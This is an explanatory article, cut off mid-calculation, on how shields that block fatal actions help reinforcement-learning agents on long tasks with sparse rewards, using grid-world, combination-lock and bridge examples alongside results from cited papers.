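# Shielding and sparse rewards: why blocking fatal actions helps a reinforcement learner on long tasks

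## What are sparse rewards, long tasks and shields?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make decisions by trial and error. After each action in its environment, the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards the behaviour that collects the most reward. The Go program AlphaGo learned this way, and engineers have applied the same method to driving, manufacturing and finance. One difficulty with the method is that some errors wreck the machine or at least end the attempt. Another is that on many tasks the only natural reward comes at the end, when the parcel has arrived or the robot is out of the building, so an agent whose attempts keep ending early may never receive a reward to learn from.

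Shielding addresses the first difficulty by using a separate component, the shield, to block actions that lead to failure while the agent is still learning. The researchers who brought shields to reinforcement learning wanted safety, but they also noticed that shielded agents often learned faster. Later work has linked this faster learning to tasks with rare rewards in particular.

### A small grid world

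The grid below has a start, a goal and two pits.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | wall | wall | closet | wall | pit | wall |
| **B** | start | floor | floor | floor | floor | goal |
| **C** | ice | ice | ice | ice | ice | pit |

The agent has four actions: north, south, east and west. On the floor an action moves it one cell, or leaves it in place if a wall or the edge of the grid is in the way. On the ice it slides one cell east at every step, whatever it chooses. The closet door locks behind the agent, so it cannot leave A3. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. An episode, meaning one attempt at the task, ends at the goal, in a pit or after 50 steps.

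In the language of the field this is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the cells), a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, whatever route the agent took to get there. A policy, π(a | s), is a rule for acting: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's aim, as Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, write it in the standard form, is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

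J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight east earns its reward of 1 on the fifth move, for a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. An agent that first bumps into walls for ten steps gets a return of 0.9¹⁴, or about 0.23.

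The value function of a policy gives the expected return from each state onwards. Under the policy "always go east", the value is 1 in B5, 0.9 in B4, 0.81 in B3, and so on down to 0.66 in B1. The ice cells and the closet have value 0 under every policy. Many learning algorithms estimate these values from experience.

At first the agent has no useful estimates. It has to balance exploration, which is trying actions without knowing what they do, against exploitation, which is taking the action that has worked best so far. On a new grid, before the agent has received any reward, exploration amounts to moving at random.

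### Rare rewards, long tasks and dead ends

A reward is sparse if it is zero except at rare events, such as reaching the goal. The toy grid has a sparse reward, and so does the simulated street map on which Ascari and colleagues tested their method. On the street map, the agent gets 1 at its destination and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends at the destination, at a safety violation or at a step limit. A reward is delayed if it arrives many steps after the actions that earned it. Sparse rewards are usually delayed, but a reward can be delayed without being sparse. For example, a factory controller might receive a reward at every step for a decision it made an hour earlier. Delay creates the problem of credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later reward.

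The horizon is the number of steps the agent must take before the task ends. A temporally extended task requires a long sequence of actions, often with stages in a set order. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; usually cited as 2018), which set out shielding for reinforcement learning, contains an early example. A robot on a 9-by-9 grid had to visit several coloured regions in a given order, and it received its reward only once it had visited them all. It also had to keep clear of walls and could not stand on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Designers sometimes shorten such tasks by giving the agent options, which are ready-made behaviours lasting several steps (say, "drive to the next crossing") that the agent selects as one decision.

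A catastrophic failure is an event that the safety specification forbids. The specification is a formal statement of what must never happen, such as "the agent is never in a pit" on the toy grid. In most experiments, violating it also ends the episode. A dead end is a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) instead defines a dead end as a state from which the agent can no longer obtain any positive reward. The two definitions agree when the only reward is at the goal.

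An agent can enter a dead end well before it fails. If it steps south from the start, it lands on C1 and can no longer succeed, although it is still five steps from falling into the pit. The rewards on those five steps are all 0, the same as on the floor, so the agent can't tell from the rewards which step was fatal. The closet is a different kind of dead end, where no failure follows and the agent stays until its 50 steps run out.

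Real systems have the same structure. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before anything abnormal is detectable. Ascari and colleagues describe a driver accelerating towards a green light, which is safe at the time but may leave too little distance to stop once the light turns red. A safety check that tests only whether the next step is a crash would allow the action that made the crash unavoidable.

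### How to build a shield

In each state, a shield restricts the agent to actions judged compatible with the safety specification. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield as a function from each state to a set of allowed actions, and requires that it change the agent's choice only when that choice is outside the set.

The classic way to construct a shield is to work backwards from failure. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review article by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) in Communications of the ACM, describes this as a search that keeps a growing set of dangerous states. On the toy grid, the search goes as follows.

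1. Put the forbidden states into the set: A5 and C6.
2. Add every state from which all actions risk entering the set. C5 qualifies, because the ice carries the agent into the pit regardless. B5 does not. It borders a pit, but the agent can still go east or west.
3. Repeat with the larger set. The next four rounds add C4, C3, C2 and C1, one cell each.
4. Stop when a round adds nothing. B1 borders the dangerous cell C1, but only one of its four actions leads there, so the floor stays outside the set.
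5. In each remaining state, allow only the actions whose every possible outcome stays outside the set.

The finished shield blocks going south anywhere along the corridor and going north from B5. It allows every other move, including useless ones such as walking into a wall.

The word "risk" in the second step matters when outcomes are uncertain. The strict version of the construction treats the environment as an opponent that always picks the worst outcome. This makes the problem a safety game, and the states left at the end are called the winning region. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, a delivery drone flies between buildings in a south-west wind. In one cell it can go north or east, and the wind can push it into a building either way, so the cell is dangerous even though the drone hasn't hit anything yet.

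The search takes time proportional to the size of the state graph, but the graph can be very large. Alechina and Logan note in their university lecture *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields* that when the specification is a formula in temporal logic (a formal language for statements about what holds always or next), the size of the game can grow double-exponentially with the length of the formula. If the search ends with no safe state left, no strict shield exists and the designer has to relax the specification.

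Alshiekh and colleagues showed that a shield can be built from an abstraction, which is much simpler than a full simulation of the world. An abstraction is a coarse finite model that includes everything the real environment might do and may include more. Their worked example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. An open valve lets in one to two litres a second, up to one litre a second flows out, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add six litres while nothing drains away. Both this limit and the lower limit of 4 litres, at which the shield opens the valve, come from the search and were not written into the rules.

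The paper also requires minimum interference, because a shield that allowed nothing would be safe in many environments too. It proves that its shields meet this requirement by showing that, for every action they block, there is some environment consistent with the abstraction in which taking that action leaves a non-zero chance of a violation, whatever the learner does afterwards. The blocking is therefore minimal relative to the abstraction, so a shield built from a crude abstraction can still block many actions that are harmless in reality.

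### Varieties of shield

Shields can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. It is usually implemented by action masking, which sets the probability of blocked actions to zero and rescales the rest. If south is masked in B1, a random agent takes each of the other three actions with probability 1/3 instead of 1/4. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. It works with any learning algorithm and even with a finished policy, but it makes it unclear which action should get the reward when, for example, the agent chose south and the shield moved it east. Alshiekh and colleagues considered either punishing the rejected action or crediting it with whatever reward followed. Under both schemes the final policy may still contain unsafe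 choices, so the shield has to stay on. Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action that the environment executed.

Shields also differ in what they protect against, which matters more for long tasks. The shield built above is an avoid shield, which only keeps the agent out of forbidden states and states that inevitably lead to them. It allows the step north from B3 into the closet, where the agent is safe but can never reach the goal. A reach-avoid shield blocks that step because it also keeps the agent out of dead ends. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) define the reach-avoid specification: from every state the shield permits, some policy must reach the forbidden states with probability 0 and the goal with probability 1.

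Even a reach-avoid shield cannot force the agent to reach the goal. An agent in B1 could walk into the western edge for ever without breaking any rule. Carr and colleagues prove that the agent eventually reaches the goal if its policy is fair, meaning that it takes every allowed action infinitely often in any state it visits infinitely often. Random exploration is fair. But the proof puts no upper bound on the number of steps, so it does not guarantee that the agent will reach the goal within a step limit.

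The stronger shield also needs a more accurate model. Transitions in the model that never occur in reality do no harm to an avoid shield, since they only make it more cautious. A reach-avoid shield needs exactly the right set of possible transitions, but not their probabilities. If the model of the toy grid wrongly contained a way out of the closet, the shield would not treat the closet as a dead end and would let the agent in.

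The remaining choice is how much risk to accept. Suppose the ice is rough, so that an agent on the ice that chooses north gets back onto the floor half the time and otherwise slides on. A strict shield comes out exactly as before, because every ice cell still carries some risk. A probabilistic shield puts a number on it. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as

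risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states and p(s′) is the lowest probability of failure that any later behaviour can achieve from s′. The shield allows the action if this risk does not exceed a threshold δ. On the rough ice p is 1/2 in C5, 1/4 in C4, and so on down to 1/32, about 3%, in C1. With δ = 0.05 the agent may step south from B1, but not from B2, where the risk is 1/16. An agent that has stepped onto C1 and slid on to C2 has no action left that meets the threshold. In such states the shield of Pranger and Könighofer falls back on the least risky action, which is north.

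A shield's risk threshold can change the route an agent takes. In one demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, the wind displaced a drone with a probability of 5%, and the shields looked 20 steps ahead. The zero-risk shield forced the drone to fly round a building, which lowered its final reward. Shields with thresholds of 3% and 5% let it fly through the gap between buildings.

A threshold on single decisions does not cap the risk of the whole task. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four successive states. In each, the agent can choose a safe action or one with a 10% chance of disaster, and the specification allows a total risk of 10%. A shield that checks only whether the specification could still be met from the current state onwards permits the risky action every time. An agent that takes it all four times has about a 34% chance of failing. The gap between the allowed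 risk and the actual risk can widen as the task gets longer.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can allow every policy within a total risk limit and also block every policy that exceeds it. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with one fatal and one harmless action, and the permitted total risk is one half. A policy that takes the fatal action only in the first room is within the limit, while one that takes it in both rooms is certain to fail. When the agent is in the first room, the shield cannot distinguish between these policies, so it must either block some permissible policy or allow an impermissible one. Heck and colleagues construct shields that respect the total limit by making the allowed actions depend on the history of the episode, but the permissive ones can require large collections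 of recorded histories.

### Convergence, benefits and drawbacks

A learning algorithm converges if, given unlimited experience, its policy settles on the best one. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that blocking actions during training does not prevent convergence, because the environment and the shield together form another Markov decision process without the unsafe actions, and an algorithm that converges on such processes in general also converges on this one.

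The argument requires the learner to have access to the shield's state as well as the environment's. The water-tank shield, for instance, counts the seconds since the valve last moved. Without that count, the learner would find the same action allowed at one moment and blocked at the next for no visible reason. On the toy grid, the current cell determines which actions are allowed, so the learner needs nothing extra. The shield's behaviour must also stay fixed over time, including the way a post-shield picks replacement actions, so the guarantee doesn't cover shields that are themselves learned during training. The learner converges on the best policy among those the shield permits, which means a longer route if the shield blocks the shortest one.

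The guarantee is that the algorithm eventually converges, with no bound on how long that takes. When rewards are sparse, an algorithm with this guarantee can still collect no reward in its first million steps.

A review by Könighofer and colleagues names two main benefits of shielding. The first is safety during and after training, which a strict shield with a correct model guarantees. The second is sample efficiency, as shielded agents often need less experience to learn a good policy, "especially when rewards are sparse", because they spend their time in safe parts of the state space. For the claim about sparse rewards, the review cites only work by Carr and colleagues on partially observable environments. It adds that a shield can handle part of what the agent would otherwise have to learn, which allows a simpler reward function.

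However, the review notes that a shield depends on a model. If the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield will not protect against it, and no shield can correct the errors of a vision system that mistakes one object for another. Computing a shield can also be hard for realistic environments, although current methods handle some models with billions of states. The drawback most relevant to distant rewards is that a shield may slow learning. An agent can learn something general about its task from unsafe states, and a restrictive shield can keep it from exploring the region where the best policy lies.

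## Why do standard learners fail when the reward is far away?

When a long task gives a single reward at the end, a learner has to find the reward, credit the early actions that led to it, and keep what it has found while training continues. An algorithm can do one of these well and still fail at another.

### Finding the reward

The combination lock is the standard example of a problem whose reward is hard to find. In each state, the agent chooses between two actions. The correct one leads to the next state, and the other leads to a dead end. The reward is 1 after H correct choices in a row and 0 everywhere else.

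An agent that picks actions at random is right with probability 1/2 at each step, so it opens the lock with probability

(1/2) × (1/2) × … × (1/2) = 2⁻ᴴ

The chance of opening the lock in one attempt is 1 in 32 for five steps, 1 in 1,024 for ten, and 1 in 1,048,576 for twenty. After a million attempts at the 20-step lock, an agent still has a 39% chance of never having opened it. The average attempt reaches a dead end after about two steps, so the agent collects a lot of data about the first few states and almost none about the last few.

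Until the first success, none of this data improves the agent. Q-learning, a classic algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far one update moves the estimate. If all estimates start at 0 and every reward is 0, the bracket is always 0. After half a million fatal first moves, the fatal action still has the same estimate as the correct one.

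Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks*, pointed out a related weakness of ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value but picks one at random with a small probability ε. The agent stores only one number per action, so it can't distinguish an action it has never tried from one it has tried many times and found to be bad.

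Policy-gradient methods estimate the gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to raise the expected return. They then move the parameters in that direction, which makes the actions of each episode more likely in proportion to the return that followed. If every return is 0, the estimated gradient is also 0. *PC-PG* (Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues, 2020) tested proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, in mazes that gave no reward. The share of the maze that PPO visited stayed roughly constant over 10 million steps.

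Even an exact gradient can be too small to learn from when the reward is far away. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, studied a chain of H + 2 states with four actions in each, where the agent can collect reward only at the far end. They proved that if the policy picks the right action with probability below 1/4 in every state, then on a long enough chain the exact gradient has size at most (1/3)^(H/4). For H = 1,000 this bound is below 10⁻¹¹⁹, although the policy's value is at least 125 below the optimum. A tiny gradient can therefore mean either that the policy is nearly optimal or that it rarely reaches the reward.

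In *Curious Explorer*, Miani, Parton and Romito (2021) explain the same effect by writing the value of a policy as a sum over states, each weighted by how often the policy visits it. An improvement in a rarely visited state barely changes the sum, even if the best policy passes through that state every time. Many convergence proofs for policy gradients avoid this problem by assuming that training episodes can start in any state. Miani and colleagues object that this assumption rarely holds in practice, because the task determines where episodes start.

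The lock is hard only for learners that explore at random. A learner can open the 20-step lock in at most 21 attempts if it remembers which actions led to the dead end and always goes to the first step where it doesn't yet know the right action, because each failure rules out one wrong action. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* notes that exploration algorithms such as E³ and R-MAX, both published in 2002, solve the chain in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with its length. ε-greedy Q-learning and ordinary policy gradients can need exponentially many steps.

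Keeping such records works when there are few states and the learner recognises them. Otherwise, the worst case is that only one sequence of actions earns the reward and nothing along the way distinguishes it from the others. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) proved in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* that any algorithm must then try about half of all sequences to have an even chance of finding the right one. With two actions and 20 steps, that is about 524,000 attempts.

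### Passing the credit back

Even when the agent reaches the goal, the reward is slow to affect the estimates for earlier states, because the Q-learning update above uses only the immediate reward and the estimate for the next state. The toy grid from the previous section shows this if γ = 0.9, the learning rate is 1, all estimates start at 0 and the agent walks straight east in every episode. In the first episode, the updates for B1 to B4 change nothing, because those moves earn no reward and lead to states worth 0. Only the move from B5 earns the reward, which raises its estimate to 1. In the second episode, the update for B4 uses this new value. The estimates for going east develop as follows.

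| Successful episodes | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The estimate at the start stays at 0 until the fifth success. In a corridor that takes 500 moves to cross, it would stay at 0 until the 500th success. With a more typical learning rate of 0.1, the estimate in B1 after five successes is only 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴, or about 0.0000066.

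The limit of one cell per episode applies to an agent that walks straight. An agent that doubles back can spread the value over several cells in one episode. Even an episode that ends in a pit helps if the agent first steps into a cell that already has a value.

On the 20-step lock, the agent has to find the reward by chance many times because credit moves back only one step with each success. After its first success, it knows only the last correct action. If it still guesses the other 19, the next success takes another 2¹⁹ attempts on average, the one after that 2¹⁸, and so on. The total is about 2.1 million attempts, twice as many as the first success alone takes. On a long corridor without traps, a wandering agent reaches the goal far more often, so the wait for the value to travel back makes up a larger share of the total.

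*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) compares ways to speed up learning on another chain, in an analysis first published in 2022. The agent starts with n₁ states to its right and n₂ to its left, and it can move in either direction. It earns a reward of 1 for leaving the chain at the right end and nothing for leaving at the left end. Some learners get an exploration bonus, an extra reward for visiting rarely seen states, and some get a learned intrinsic reward, an extra reward function that the algorithm adjusts during training to speed up progress towards the real reward.

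| Simplified learner | Steps to learn the best policy | With n₁ = 20 and n₂ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No extra reward | at least 2^(n₁−1) on average | at least 524,288 |
| Learned intrinsic reward only | at least 2^(n₁−1) on average | at least 524,288 |
| Exploration bonus only | n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2) | 540 |
| Both | at most n₁ + n₂ + 2 | at most 27 |

The learned reward doesn't help by itself, because the algorithm has no basis for adjusting it until the agent receives the real reward. Once the bonus has led the agent to the goal, the learned reward reduces the remaining training by a factor of at least n₁. This is about the reduction we would expect if the value otherwise needed one pass along the chain for each state.

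The exponential figures seem to depend on how Devidze's simplified learner explores, since an agent on the chain can undo a wrong step by going back. An agent that chose its direction by tossing a coin at every step would therefore leave the 20-and-5 chain at the rewarded end in 6 out of 27 attempts, typically within a few hundred steps. On the combination lock a wrong step is final, which is why blocking fatal actions can matter so much there.

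Two common techniques speed up the passing of credit. The first, multi-step returns, replaces the one-step target in the Q-learning update with the sum of the next n rewards plus the estimate for the state after them:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ max Q(sₙ, a)

With n = 5, the first successful walk on the toy grid updates all five cells at once. But every action in those steps gets credit, including walking into walls, so the learner needs many episodes to average out the irrelevant moves. Policy-gradient methods that use the return of the whole episode have the same advantage and drawback.

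The other technique is experience replay. The learner stores past steps in a buffer and trains on them repeatedly, as in the deep Q-network (DQN), a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. If the learner replayed the five moves of the first successful walk in reverse order, it would produce the last row of the corridor table without another success. But standard replay draws steps at random. With a million steps in the buffer, a given step from a successful walk turns up about once in 31,000 batches of 32. Replay reduces the need to repeat a success, but the learner must still reach the reward the first time without its help.

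Discounting weakens the signal further. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 500 steps away is worth 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. To choose well, the learner has to detect even smaller differences between actions. Wasting one step lowers the value by 1%, or about 0.00007, and a neural network's errors can easily be larger than that.

Raising γ to 0.999 increases the value at the start to 0.61, but the learner then has to estimate sums over many more future steps. Agarwal and colleagues treat 1/(1 − γ) as the horizon in their bounds, which gives 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. Options instead reduce the number of decisions between the start and the goal.

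### Keeping what was found

An algorithm that reaches a reward may still settle on the wrong behaviour or stop looking for something better. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with a harder lock, the Bidirectional Diabolical Combination Lock. The agent's first action takes it into one of two locks. At each level, 9 of the 10 actions lead to a dead state from which it can't recover. One lock ends in a reward of 5 and the other in a reward of 2, but the agent can't tell at the entrance which is which. Each correct move also carries a penalty of 1/H, where H is the length of the lock, while moving into a dead state carries no penalty.

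The paper compared plain PPO, PPO with random network distillation (RND), and its own algorithm, PC-PG, over 20 random seeds. RND adds a bonus for states that look unfamiliar to the learner. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded.

| Algorithm | H = 2 | H = 5 | H = 10 | H = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO with RND | 75% | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| PC-PG | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

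Agarwal and colleagues attribute PPO's failures to the small penalty for correct moves, which drew it into the dead states. In the better lock at H = 5, a correct move carries a penalty of 0.2, and an agent acting at random then has only a one-in-ten chance of surviving the next level. If the agent keeps acting at random, the correct opening move inside the lock is worth about −0.22 on average, while a fatal one is worth 0. An agent that improves on its early experience will therefore learn to enter a dead state at once.

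The experiment does not show how much this effect contributed to the failure, though. At H = 5, random play reaches the end of a lock about once in 100,000 attempts, so PPO might have failed anyway.

The same pattern appeared in MountainCar, a task without dead states. A simulated car receives a reward of 100 for reaching the top of a hill and a small penalty for using its engine, and PPO quickly learned to do nothing.

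PPO with RND failed differently. The RND bonus got the agent past the misleading penalties to the end of one lock, but the agent often kept returning to that lock. A policy-gradient method learns from the episodes that its current policy produces. Once the agent had found a reward, the updates made the route to it more likely, and the policy soon became almost deterministic. The agent then rarely tried the other lock, so it had no data that would shift the policy back towards it. Agarwal and colleagues call this forgetting. In about half the runs, the agent found the smaller reward first and never collected the larger one.

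PC-PG avoids this by storing its earlier policies in a collection called the policy cover. It starts new exploration from states that those policies reach, and it adds a reward bonus for states that the collection as a whole has rarely visited. When the current policy settles on one lock, the older policies still reach the other. In this test, all three algorithms received a clear code for the lock, the state and the time step. A learner working from camera images would find it harder to judge which states are new.

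### When random exploration is enough

PPO and DQN solve many long tasks in practice, though they would fail on nearly all of them if random exploration always worked as badly as it does on a combination lock. To find out why they succeed, Laidlaw and colleagues assembled 155 deterministic environments from Atari games, the Procgen games and the MiniGrid grid worlds, and computed a complete table of states for each.

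In about two-thirds of the environments, an agent could act optimally by always taking the action that gives the highest average return if all later actions are random. PPO found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 80 of the 104 environments with this property, but in only 15 of the 51 without it.

The rule suggests a simple algorithm, which they call Greedy Over Random Policy. In its basic form it works as follows.

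1. From the start, try each action m times and finish every episode with random actions.
2. Average the returns and fix the action with the best average as the first move.
3. Replay that move, then choose the second move in the same way, and so on to the end.

If looking one action ahead is not enough, the algorithm tries every sequence of k actions before switching to random play. With A actions to choose from, the effective horizon is the smallest value of

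k + log_A(m)

for which the algorithm has at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. For an episode of T steps, the algorithm needs T² times A to the power of the effective horizon, whereas the worst case for random exploration has T itself in the exponent.

On the 20-step combination lock, the one-action rule picks the correct first move, because random play after that move succeeds once in 2¹⁹ episodes and random play after the wrong move never does. But the algorithm needs on the order of 2¹⁹ episodes per action to detect the difference, so the effective horizon is about 20, the full length of the task.

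Now suppose the lock gives one point for every correct choice before the first mistake, but still only at the very end. The reward is just as delayed as before, but random play after a correct first move earns about 2 points on average, against 0 after a wrong one, so a learner can tell the two moves apart within a few episodes. The effective horizon is short and hardly depends on the length of the lock. Delay alone therefore does not make random exploration fail, although a one-step learner still has to pass the credit back to earlier moves.

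Real environments can be more like the second lock than the first. For the opening 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, Laidlaw and colleagues calculated an effective horizon of at most 10.2. The worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ training steps, but PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million. Across the environments that PPO solved, its training time had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the prediction from the effective horizon. DQN's training time predicted PPO's about equally well, with a correlation of 0.77.

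The pattern also holds with some randomness. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) changed the same environments so that each step had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of them, the one-action rule still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return.

The evidence is weaker for very long tasks. The 155 environments run for only 10 to 200 steps, and calculating the effective horizon requires a complete table of states, which nobody has for a real robot. For full-length Atari games, Laidlaw and colleagues could only compare the algorithms' scores. Greedy Over Random Policy beat both PPO and DQN in two of seven games, and one of them in three more.

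The effective horizon also depends on how the agent explores. The definition allows any exploration policy, not only the random one, and Laidlaw and colleagues used this to predict how much PPO would gain from starting with a pre-trained policy in 82 of the environments. A better way of exploring can therefore make a task easier to learn even if the reward stays just as sparse.

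## How does blocking fatal actions change the odds of reaching the reward?

A random agent reaches a distant goal only if it survives long enough and its wandering happens to lead there. A shield improves its chance of surviving. How much this helps depends on the length of the task and on which mistakes the shield doesn't block.

### The survival factor

Suppose that every step of exploration is fatal with probability q and that the route to the goal takes L steps. The agent then survives the whole route with probability

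(1 − q) × (1 − q) × … × (1 − q) = (1 − q)ᴸ

The agent's chance of reaching the goal is this survival factor times the chance it would have if nothing could kill it. A shield that blocks every fatal action sets q to 0, so the factor is 1. Without a shield, the factor takes the following values.

| Risk per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
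| 1% | 90% | 61% | 13% | 1 in 23,000 |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 1 in 28,500 | 1 in 2 × 10²² |

For small q, the factor is roughly e^(−qL), where qL is the expected number of fatal actions over the route. When qL is well below 1, a shield helps little. When qL is above 1, the benefit grows exponentially with task length.

The problem remains even if the agent knows the route, as long as it keeps exploring. Take an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 on a path where two of the four actions are fatal. It picks a fatal action on 5% of its steps, so it completes a 200-step route about once in 28,500 episodes. If the goal is further away, the agent rarely gets to explore beyond step 200, even though it has learned the first 200 steps perfectly.

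*On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Kartal and colleagues, 2019) calculates the same factor for Pommerman, a board game in which four players try to blow each other up. The agent has to clear a path to its opponents with bombs that explode ten steps after it lays them, and it gets a reward only at the end of the game. On a typical starting board, an agent that moves at random after laying a bomb dies in its own blast about 40% of the time. If it needs eight bombs to reach an opponent, it survives them all with probability 0.6⁸, or about 1.7%. The risk per bomb varies a lot with the surroundings. It falls to 16% in the middle of an empty board, while in a long corridor only one of the 5⁹ possible action sequences (about 2 million) gets the agent out of the blast.

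Gao and colleagues trained PPO with and without a module that removes fatal actions. The module allows an action only if the agent would still have time to reach a safe cell before the next explosion. PPO learned to win with the module, but without it never won in 5,000 training rounds of 80 games each, even against opponents that stood still. Both agents also received small rewards along the way, such as for destroying walls, so the rarity of the final reward cannot fully explain PPO's failure without the module.

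### A bridge of ten steps

The survival factor treats the length of the route as fixed, but a random agent also wanders back and forth. The invented bridge example below accounts for this, and its figures are calculated, not measured.

The agent starts at position 0 and receives a reward of 1 at position 10. At each position it chooses at random among four actions: forward, back and two side moves. Either side move drops it into the river and ends the episode. Moving back at position 0 leaves it in place.

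Let h(n) be the probability of reaching the goal from position n. Half of the actions are fatal and contribute nothing, so for positions 1 to 9

h(n) = ¼ h(n + 1) + ¼ h(n − 1), which gives h(n + 1) = 4h(n) − h(n − 1)

At the start, h(0) = ¼ h(1) + ¼ h(0), so h(1) = 3h(0). Applying the rule repeatedly gives the probability at each position as a multiple of h(0):

1, 3, 11, 41, 153, 571, 2,131, 7,953, 29,681, 110,771, 413,403

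At position 10 the agent has arrived, so h(10) = 1 and h(0) = 1/413,403. On average, the agent crosses the bridge once in 413,403 episodes. Half of all steps are fatal, so an average episode lasts about two steps, and the first success takes about 827,000 steps in total on average.

Now let a shield block the side moves. The agent goes forward or back with probability ½ each and can't fall, so it will arrive eventually. Let d(n) be the average number of steps it needs to get from position n to position n + 1. At the start, every second attempt to move succeeds, so d(0) = 2. Further along, half of the moves take the agent back one position, and it then has to make up that position and try again:

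d(n) = 1 + ½ [d(n − 1) + d(n)], which gives d(n) = d(n − 1) + 2

The ten positions take 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 steps, which add up to 110. For a bridge of length N, the total is N(N + 1).

The shield removes the deaths and also halves the number of actions. To separate these effects, suppose the bridge has walls, so that a side move only bumps the agent into a wall and wastes a step. Without a shield, the agent then needs 220 steps on average.

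| Length of bridge | Fatal side moves | Side moves into a wall | Side moves blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,140 steps | 60 steps | 30 steps |
| 10 | 827,000 steps | 220 steps | 110 steps |
| 20 | 430 billion steps | 840 steps | 420 steps |

On the ten-step bridge, making the side moves harmless makes the search about 3,800 times faster. Removing them from the list of actions only doubles the speed again. Almost all of the gain therefore comes from removing the risk of an irreversible fall. With fatal side moves, each extra position multiplies the search time by about 3.7. With walls or a shield, the time grows only with the square of the length.

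The table counts steps because counting episodes would exaggerate the shield's benefit. The shielded agent succeeds in a single episode, but that episode lasts 110 steps on average, about 55 times as long as a typical episode without the shield. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) plots its training curves against steps for the same reason.

An agent without a shield reaches the goal only if it happens to walk almost straight there, while a shielded agent can wander and still reach it. Nearly all the unshielded agent's successes come from the few crossings that are short. A successful crossing takes about 12 steps on average, and ten forward moves in a row account for 39% of all successes. If every crossing took 110 steps, the agent would survive one with probability 2⁻¹¹⁰, or about 1 in 10³³, which is far below its actual chance.

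Meier and Mujika (2022), in *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions*, built a maze on the same principle to test an algorithm that discovers skills without being given a task. The maze has 32 by 32 cells, and the agent can move in four directions or stay still. Inside a "danger zone", moving up, moving down and staying still all end the episode. Meier and Mujika calculated that a random agent starting in the top left corner would need about 7 × 10²⁷ episodes to reach the bottom right. At their simulator's speed of about a million steps a second, that would take more than 200 trillion years, even if each episode lasted only one step.

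They did not test a shield on this maze. If a shield blocked the three fatal actions and the agent could undo every remaining move, then by a standard bound on random walks, the average search would take at most 1,024 (cells) × 5 (actions) × 1,023 (moves in the longest possible route), or about 5 million steps. The same simulator would run that many steps in about five seconds.

### A lock that sends the agent back to the start

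On the 20-step combination lock, a wrong choice leads to a dead end. Suppose instead that it sends the agent back to the start. Nothing on this lock is forbidden, so an avoid shield does nothing. A reach-avoid shield does nothing either, because the goal stays reachable from every state. A random agent still has to make 20 correct choices in a row, and on average this takes it

2 + 2² + 2³ + … + 2²⁰ = 2²¹ − 2

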